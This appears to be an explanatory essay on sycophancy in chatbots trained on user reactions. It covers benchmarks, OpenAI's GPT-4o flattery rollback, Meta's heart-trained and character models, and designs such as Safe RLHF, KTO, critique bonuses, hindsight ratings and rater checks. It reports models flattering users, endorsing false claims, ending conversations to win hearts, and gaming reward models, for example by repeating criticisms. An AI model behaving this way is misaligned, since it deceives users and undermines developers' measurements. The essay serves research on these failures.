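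The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% from moderately open users and 14.0% from very open ones. Inappropriate agreement was therefore most common when a correction was most likely to annoy the user, even though no one was rating the models during the test. The messages also differed in other ways, so confirming that openness caused the difference would require an experiment that changes only the signs of openness in the same message.

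Many chatbots also receive a stored description of the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching one-paragraph profile directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests that the models used the profile's content to predict what the user wanted to hear. The profiles were synthetic and fitted the messages closely, so the effect may be smaller with the patchy information that real chatbots store.

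Other tests give very different rates because they count different things. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom others on the site had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases. This measure depends on those judgments being right. ELEPHANT, a benchmark described in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, avoids this dependence by presenting both sides of a moral conflict. Models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

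A low score on SycoDrift doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. None of its messages makes a claim that the researchers classed as valid, so a model that challenged every user would score 0%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader can recognise unjustified challenges to valid claims, but their headline rate counts only inappropriate agreement. Adding messages from users who are right would show whether a low-scoring model had learned to judge claims or merely to disagree.

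## Deployed chatbots trained on user reactions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode resembles the loan example in this respect, but OpenAI's explanation is more complicated.

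### Several changes at once

OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals determine which answers training favours. Besides the thumbs signal, the April update included changes to the model's memory of users and its use of recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

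Changes can easily pass separate tests and fail in combination. Suppose corrections initially score 0.5 higher than answers that agree with a mistaken user, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. If the starting model agrees 40% of the time and β = 10, the reweighting formula gives these rates of agreement after training:

| Changes included | Lead of corrections | Agreement after training |
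| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Any one | 0.3 | 3% |
| Any two | 0.1 | 20% |
| All three | −0.1 | 64% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see at most 3% agreement. Removing the thumbs signal from the finished update would lower agreement from 64% to 20%, but so would removing either of the other two changes. To find out how much each change contributed, the developer would have to train a model on each of the eight combinations.

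OpenAI's account, published a week after the release, reports no comparison of this kind. It says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The article doesn't describe the evidence for that conclusion.

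The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The new thumbs signal therefore can't account for all of the problem. But earlier versions had learned from users too. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, that engineers had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. So comparing the April version with its predecessor would not show how a model behaves without user feedback.

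### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

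Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the model was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but its release process included no specific test for it. The company had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

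The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because both measured users' immediate reactions. If users like flattery, a flattering model will score well on both. Counting how often the model endorsed false claims would have been more informative.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained almost immediately after the release. One user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". These users may have had different tastes from those in the test. Compliments can also lose their appeal once people learn that everyone gets them, which a user can't tell from a single compliment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

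On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Users' complaints helped to correct the flattery, which their approval had probably helped to cause. The complaints described the problem to people who could act on it, whereas the thumbs ratings had gone into training as numbers.

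OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In the earlier post, it had promised to change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

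### OpenAI's later use of feedback

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users disliked the colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

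In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". His memo linked this goal to the company's position on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Schechner and colleagues also report that OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence on later models. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback against expert review and safety testing. These statements are compatible, since a developer can use a signal more effectively without increasing its weight. But the article doesn't state the weight or describe any test of the adjusted training, so readers can't judge whether it solved the problem.

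People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The same versions did much better than expected on LM Arena. If that is right, the feedback mainly taught the model to give answers people enjoyed.

### Training on hearts

Meta published a more detailed test of user feedback, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to the chatbot's answers. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Giving hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active then. This correlation may arise because people who already like a chatbot are more likely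 both to send it hearts and to keep using it.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues labelled these messages 1 and all others 0, then trained a reward model to predict the label. Because hearts were rare, they over-sampled the messages with hearts to make up 100,000 of the million training examples. They define the 0 label on the other 900,000 as negative feedback, but most of those messages had received no reaction.

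Suppose users give a heart to one in 2,000 corrections of a loan calculation and one in 500 friendly farewells. Almost all of these responses are labeled 0, meaning no heart, but the reward model learns that a farewell is four times as likely to earn a heart. If users also give a heart to one in 2,000 rude answers, a correction scores no higher than a rude answer, because a response that gets no heart is labeled 0 whether the user is satisfied or angry.

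Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from verdicts on single answers instead of comparisons. They took pairs of answers that raters had compared, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels predicted raters' preferences only about 3% less accurately than one trained on whole pairs. But a 0 in this test meant that someone had preferred another answer, so the result doesn't show that silence works equally well as a negative label.

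The reward model also gave valid refusals lower scores, because users seldom give hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Filtering such cases out of the data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward learned from expert annotators and 0.3 for the safety reward, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts. In this table, the figures for hearts and for messages containing "bye" come from the live trial and the researchers' analysis of the models' answers. The other rows come from tests on fixed sets of prompts.

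| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is hard to attribute to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because one person can send many prompts.

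Helpfulness and safety both got worse in Han and colleagues' results, although they write in their introduction that the models maintained both. They describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in Bradley–Terry scores mean little because only the differences between scores matter. If the average difference held for every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time over the answer from the version with a weight of 0.1, and about 56% of the time over the answer from the version with a weight of 0.3.

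### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model apparently learned to associate farewells with hearts, although the farewell may have had little to do with the user's satisfaction. The trained model began to end conversations that users had not finished. One user typed gibberish several times, and the model said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

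The farewells were too rare to explain most of the increase in hearts. Between the baseline and the version with a weight of 0.3, the share of messages containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points. If each extra farewell was twice as likely to get a heart as an average message, this would raise total hearts by only about 2%. The change in tone probably contributed more. The researchers found that answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

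Han and colleagues' usual checks had suggested that the reward model was good. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live trials. Given one message that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two messages usually came from different conversations, so it could do well by recognising that a conversation was friendly or about to end. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The researchers recommend using it to screen new models only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

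### Biases in the signals from Meta's AI characters

A second team at Meta used similar feedback more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to use the characters more, so a trial could count as a success without users learning anything true or useful. The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two answers. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment.

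At first, the predictions looked useful. Those for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided that four biases made user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, then rewarded the final answer. A model trained on their ratings would learn to give a long answer immediately instead of asking what the user meant.
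- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation.
- The reward models relied too much on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest answer.

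The first two biases directly favour some answers over others. In the loan example, a chatbot that asks whether the 6% rate is annual or monthly may get no reaction, while one that guesses gets a thumbs-up if it guesses right. The other two should matter less when training compares several answers to the same message, because points added to every answer cancel out. They still do harm if the reward model learns to score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer, or if the chatbot can earn points by steering a conversation towards romance.

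Nie and colleagues compare the bias towards endings to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The comparison is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts when in a conversation users gave their ratings. The Meta team also gives no figures for the size of any of the four biases.

At least one unwanted behaviour had a source other than the raters. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to imitate the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

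### The failed version and the limits of ranking

Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight versions of the character model on the public in seven-day trials. It measured engagement by "breadth", the average share of periods in which a user was active, and "depth", the average amount of activity among people who used the characters at all. Seven versions increased both. The exception, the twelfth version, raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%.

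The reward models had given conflicting predictions. One, based on conversations with real users, scored the twelfth version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. Another, based on conversations with internal testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model for user conversations. Emoji use had also surged, but the eleventh version had a similar surge and still raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone are unlikely to explain the failure.

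The team now treats a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning. It also aims to keep the rate at which the models prefer a new version below 65%, ideally around 60%, though the limit is 70% elsewhere in the report. One failure isn't enough to establish exactly where the danger begins.

Nie and colleagues say this failure and the four biases are why they no longer consider user signals as a direct reward. They don't explain what part the signals played in the failed version. They now use predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help rank candidate answers. If the top-ranked answer to a message scores high enough, they train the next version to imitate it.

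Ranking limits how much one round of training can increase a bad habit. If the model writes four candidates and only the top-ranked one is kept, any kind of answer can become at most four times as common among the kept answers. Farewells that start at 1% of answers can reach at most 4%, but under the reweighting formula they could rise to almost 100% if β were large enough.

The protection weakens with repetition, because another round could raise the 4% to 16%. Meta built a new set of examples for each version of its character model, so small biases could accumulate. Han and colleagues also trained their models by repeatedly picking the best of four candidates, and farewells still became more common. Ranking mainly by annotators' preferences probably helps the character model more. Meta could test this by training two models that differ only in whether user signals serve as a reward or as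 part of the ranking.

### Reactions and users' interests

In all three cases, the developers combined user feedback with other rewards. Han and colleagues could see the downsides of user feedback more clearly than OpenAI could because they varied the weight on hearts and kept the other rewards the same.

Live trials give good evidence that a change in the model changed what users did, because the company assigns people to versions at random. But if the chatbot approves a user's wrong loan total, the user may send a heart and come back the next day, which would count as a success on every engagement measure in these trials.

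Waiting longer to see who returns doesn't solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, but either way it is a poor sign that someone is doing well.

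Another weakness of the depth measure in Meta's character trials is that it leaves out people who stop using the characters. Suppose 50 people chat for 10 minutes a week and another 50 for 30 minutes. If the first group leaves, depth rises from 20 minutes a week to 30, although total use falls by a quarter. Nie and colleagues also report breadth, which should reveal such a loss, but neither measure shows whether the remaining users benefit.

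A company could run a better trial by asking users a week later whether the advice had worked, and by having experts judge a random sample of answers without knowing which version of the chatbot produced them. Users who never discovered that the advice was wrong might still say it worked, so the expert check would matter most where a wrong answer looks convincing.

The main evidence in all three cases comes from the companies that built the chatbots. The press reports add detail about OpenAI's decisions, but rely partly on anonymous employees. OpenAI's posts give no figures for how much sycophancy increased or how heavily thumbs ratings were weighted. The Meta teams publish many more numbers, but outsiders can't repeat the trials without access to Meta's users. The companies' reports of failures, such as the needless farewells, are easier to believe than their claims that a product remained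 helpful and safe, because companies have little reason to invent failures.

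## Tests of other ways to collect and use feedback

A thumbs-down doesn't explain what was wrong, and users often give it before they know whether the answer was right. Penalising agreement or using reactions only to rank candidate answers doesn't supply that information. Other designs include asking raters separate questions, asking for their reasons, waiting until the consequences are known, or checking which raters are trustworthy.

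### A cap on harmful answers

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked paid annotators to compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, an annotator can rate the more complete answer as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful. The annotators also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm.

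The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the labels train a cost model, which learns to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so without the labels a developer would have no meaningful place to set a limit.

Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a cap. To do this, the algorithm maximises

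reward − λ × cost

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. It works like the disapproval weight w, except that the algorithm adjusts it during training:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − cap)

λ rises while the average cost is above the cap, which gives cost more weight, and falls once the average cost is below the cap.

The earlier learner chooses between option A, which gives 6 units and draws disapproval 80% of the time, and option B, which gives 4 units and draws disapproval 10% of the time. In this example, the cost is disapproval, with a cap of 30%, and κ and α are both 1.

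| Updates so far | λ | Chance of choosing A | Rate of disapproval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 79% | 65% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 61% | 53% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 36% | 35% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 25% | 27% |

After overshooting, λ settles at about 4.2, where the learner chooses A 29% of the time and the rate of disapproval is 30%. A fixed weight of 4.2 would give the same result, but the designer would have to find that number first.

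Dai and colleagues put a small language model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of this training. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to a set of test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also rated the final model as much more helpful, so it wasn't avoiding harm simply by refusing everything. On the usual Elo scale, its scores imply that annotators would prefer its answers to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Between rounds, the researchers also collected new prompts that had made the model misbehave, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

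Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately seems to have made the data less noisy. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The evidence that λ needs to adjust itself is weaker. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and GPT-4 preferred the answers from the self-adjusting version. But in theory a fixed weight equal to the final λ leads to the same policy, as in the example with A and B. The researchers tested no weights between 2 and 5, so they may have missed a good one. How λ changes during training could also matter, because real training only approximates the best policy.

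A cap on the average cost can also allow a few very harmful answers. If 95% of answers have a cost of −5 and the other 5% a cost of 20, the average is −3.75, which satisfies the cap of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in the later rounds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer. It also describes several successors to Dai and colleagues' method. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the self-adjusting multiplier and extends the training to models that also process images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.

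Whether a cap would reduce sycophancy depends on what it limits. If it limited users' thumbs-downs, λ would rise until the assistant let enough mistakes pass without comment to meet the cap. A developer would do better to cap false statements and maximise users' approval within that limit, but that requires raters who can recognise them.

### Good and bad marks on single answers

Safe RLHF still relies on comparisons, whereas chatbot users usually mark one answer as good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) designed KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, to train a language model directly on such marks. It needs no separate reward model, because it applies the reweighting formula in reverse. If training has made an answer more likely, the model is acting as though that answer had a high score:

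implied score = (1/β) × ln(current probability / starting probability)

KTO subtracts a reference point, the average implied score of the model's current answers. Call the difference g, and let σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). Training maximises the sum of

- w_good × σ(g) for each answer marked good
- w_bad × σ(−g) for each answer marked bad

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to feel losses more strongly. In KTO, however, the developer chooses the weight for each kind of mark and can make either kind count for more.

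The weights determine how much disapproval an answer can receive before training makes it less likely. If a fraction b of the marks on an answer are bad, training favours the answer as long as

w_good × (1 − b) > w_bad × b

With equal weights, KTO discourages a type of response when more than 50% of its marks are bad. Doubling w_good, the weight on good marks, raises that limit to 67%. If users mark down 60% of corrections, whether right or wrong, as in an earlier example, KTO with equal weights would discourage all corrections. Doubling w_good would prevent that, but KTO would no longer discourage the wrong corrections either.

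In KTO, a mark has less effect on an answer whose probability has already changed a lot. At g = 3 or g = −3, the effect is less than a fifth of what it is at g = 0. This limits the damage from a few mistaken marks, but marking answers as bad also does little to reverse a habit that training has already strongly reinforced.

Good and bad marks can also differ in how much they reveal. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Training usually marks only the choice, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Judged against critiques written by people, the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a small specialised model's. It was almost always flawed when the choice was incorrect. A bad mark was therefore much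 stronger evidence of poor reasoning than a good mark was of sound reasoning. However, these choices had known labels, and a user's thumbs-down could be much less reliable.

### Written reasons

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a reward model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first, but its stated reason is that both are accurate and the first is better organised. A human critic instead faults the second for historical errors. If training rewards only the choice, the reward model can learn to prefer organised answers without learning to detect errors.

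Wang and colleagues therefore gave the reward model a bonus for reasons that resembled a person's. GPT-5 mini, another language model, picked out the main points in both critiques and measured their overlap with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's points that match the person's, and recall is the share of the person's points that the model made. A correct choice earned 1 point, plus the bonus if F1 was above 0.5. An incorrect choice earned nothing, whatever the critique contained.

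If the bonus depended only on recall, the model could earn it by criticising everything. When a person makes two points and the model makes ten that include both, recall is 100%, but precision is 20% and F1 is only 0.33. Wang and colleagues tried using recall alone, and the model learned to make too many criticisms and its benchmark performance fell.

F1 had a loophole as well. Late in long training runs, the model repeated the same criticism many times, and its bonuses rose while its choices got worse. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. Written reasons carry more information than a mark, but a model can learn to exploit the way a program converts them into a number.

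The human critiques did help the scoring model. In a small sample of 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 86% of the time when it could compare the critique with a person's, and 49% when it judged the critique without one.

People had written critiques for only about 36,000 of the 164,000 pairs of answers used in training. A second model predicted the bonus for the rest. It had to keep learning because a fixed version became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

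The final 7-billion-parameter reward model was slightly better at picking the preferred answer than the same model trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 64.8% on seven benchmarks, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, about 2 points above the 61.6% average without the bonus. They also trained a chatbot with each reward model. AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-based reward model 52% of the time and the other chatbot 39% of the time, and the rest were ties.

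None of the seven benchmarks specifically tests sycophancy. In the loan example, a written reason could show whether the user disputes the arithmetic or only dislikes the tone, and a developer could then ignore an objection that is plainly wrong. But this training rewards the model for repeating people's reasons, including bad ones, so if annotators criticise an answer for contradicting the user, the reward model will learn to make the same criticism.

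### Ratings after the consequences

A user who gives reasons immediately may still be wrong about how things will turn out. *RLHS* tests whether feedback improves when raters learn the consequences before giving it. Most of its experiments involve a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products, such as the resolution of a television, while the customer has to ask about them. If the customer needs 8K resolution and none of the televisions has it, a false assurance that one does may please the customer, who finds out the truth only when the television arrives.

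In the training data, a language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and compared two conversations with different assistants. Under ordinary RLHF, it compared them immediately afterward. Under reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it compared them after being told whether the product met the customer's needs. This simulated outcome depended on the product's actual features rather than the assistant's claims, so the assistant gained less by exaggerating.

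The researchers scored each decision by its true benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, one small model reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18.

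The researchers then recruited 200 people online to test models trained in each of the two ways. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned an assistant, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and all participants rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
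| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would have given a developer no reason to prefer either model.

The effect is large, but the experiment used only ten shopping scenarios and pre-generated assistant replies. Researchers also assigned the participants' requirements. People spending their own money might check an assistant's claims more carefully.

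People who bought nothing in this experiment learned nothing more in hindsight, so an assistant that wrongly dismissed a suitable product would avoid the disappointment that follows a bad purchase. This resembles the hot stove effect. But an assistant that talked everyone out of buying would score 0, so the average of 0.43 shows that the hindsight-trained model also helped people find suitable products.

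Training with hindsight reduced sycophancy much less outside the shop. On a separate test of how far answers shifted with the user's preferences, the original model scored 68.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with hindsight.

The method also needs a simulator that can correctly predict what will happen. In the shop, the simulator can look up the resolution of a television. In the loan example, it has to work out that the rate should be 0.5% a month and that the client will eventually notice the mistake. If it uses the user's 0.6% instead, the simulated client will be satisfied and the wrong answer will get a good rating. When the researchers used the small assistant model itself as the simulator, the benefit was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a much larger simulator. They acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would be harder to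 simulate.

### Checking the raters

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that gets scores from many raters, most of whom are biased. They analyse the learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. A good learning algorithm makes mistakes less and less often, so its regret per choice shrinks towards zero, but if regret is calculated from scores that measure the wrong thing, the learner can still be choosing badly.

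Suppose correcting a user's mistake is truly worth 1 and agreeing with it is worth 0. Two of ten raters give these scores, and the other eight reverse them. The average score is then 0.2 for correcting and 0.8 for agreeing, so a learner that follows the average will correct users less and less often.

| Answers so far | Corrections among them | Regret on the raters' scores | Regret on the true values |
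| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 90 | 9,850 |

The raters score each correction 0.6 lower than an agreement, although its true value is 1 higher. Ghasemi and Crowley prove more generally that if the raters' favourite option is worse than the best one by Δ, the true regret after T choices is at least T × Δ, minus a term that grows roughly with the square root of T. A faster learner does worse because it settles on the wrong option sooner.

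More ratings from the same people won't help, and neither will taking the median, since the majority is biased. Ghasemi and Crowley instead have the learner occasionally check the raters against something it knows to be true. After each check, every rater's weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × |rater's score − known value|)

The algorithm then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average score. In the example, the biased raters are off by 1 at each check and start with 80% of the weight. With η = 0.5, their share falls to 71% after one check, 47% after three and 3% after ten. Correcting users has the higher weighted score from the third check onwards.

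The experiments used simulated raters, 80% of whom were biased. In one task, an agent moved around a grid where the biased raters praised a worthless square and understated the danger of lava. In another, an agent controlled a simulated one-legged robot while the biased raters penalised it for moving. The third task was to choose among ten options. Ghasemi and Crowley report that their method recovered good behaviour in all three tasks. An established method that estimates raters' reliability from how much they agree with one another worked well when 20% of raters were biased, but failed when most were.

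Some of these tests were easy. Stepping in lava is worth −50, but the biased raters score it as −1. At η = 0.5, one check on a lava square multiplies their weight by exp(−24.5), or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. For the robot, the paper describes a check on whether effort produced movement, but its list of settings has the true reward as the check signal. If the list is right, the agent received the true reward on about a tenth of its steps and could have learned from those steps alone. A comparison with an agent that did so would show whether the raters contributed anything.

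The proof assumes that honest raters are closer to the known values than biased ones. That may not hold for language models, because a rater can be excellent at arithmetic and still reward flattery in comments on a poem. Suppose the checks cover only arithmetic, and the biased raters are off by 0.5 on average while the honest ones are off by 0.6. After 50 checks at η = 0.5, the biased raters' share of the weight rises from 80% to 98%. Separate weights for each subject would help only in subjects where the developer has known values to check ratings against.

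Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that a rater who adapts to the checks can't keep both a large bias and its influence. If the known values are off by 1 unit on average, the limit on the bias is 2 units. A bias of that size could still reverse a choice between options that differ by less than 2 units. The proof also assumes that the checks are unbiased measurements of the true value. A rater who can tell which answers can be checked could be honest about those and biased about the rest.

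The method needs at least one unbiased rater. The paper describes all the weights as falling to zero when every rater is biased, but its algorithm rescales them to add up to 1, so the learner will still follow at least one biased rater.

The simulated raters scored every action on the same numerical scale. A chatbot answer usually gets a reaction from at most one user, and many users react too rarely for a developer to check them ten times. The method would probably suit paid annotators better, because a developer can mix questions with known answers into their work.

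### Tests with real people

| Design | Source of the training feedback | Test of the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness with a cap on harm | Paid annotators | Paid annotators and GPT-4 |
| Written critiques | People's choices and critiques, with predicted bonuses where critiques were missing | Benchmarks, several based on people's choices, and AI judges |
| Ratings after consequences | A language model | 200 people recruited online |
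| Checks on raters | Simulated raters | Simulated tasks |

KTO can learn from real users' marks, but it also learns any bias in them. Of the four designs in the table, only hindsight feedback was tested on people who made decisions based on a chatbot's advice, and those people didn't provide the feedback used to train the chatbot. None of the four experiments asked users to rate answers to their own questions, although Shapira and colleagues expect training on such ratings to produce the most sycophancy.
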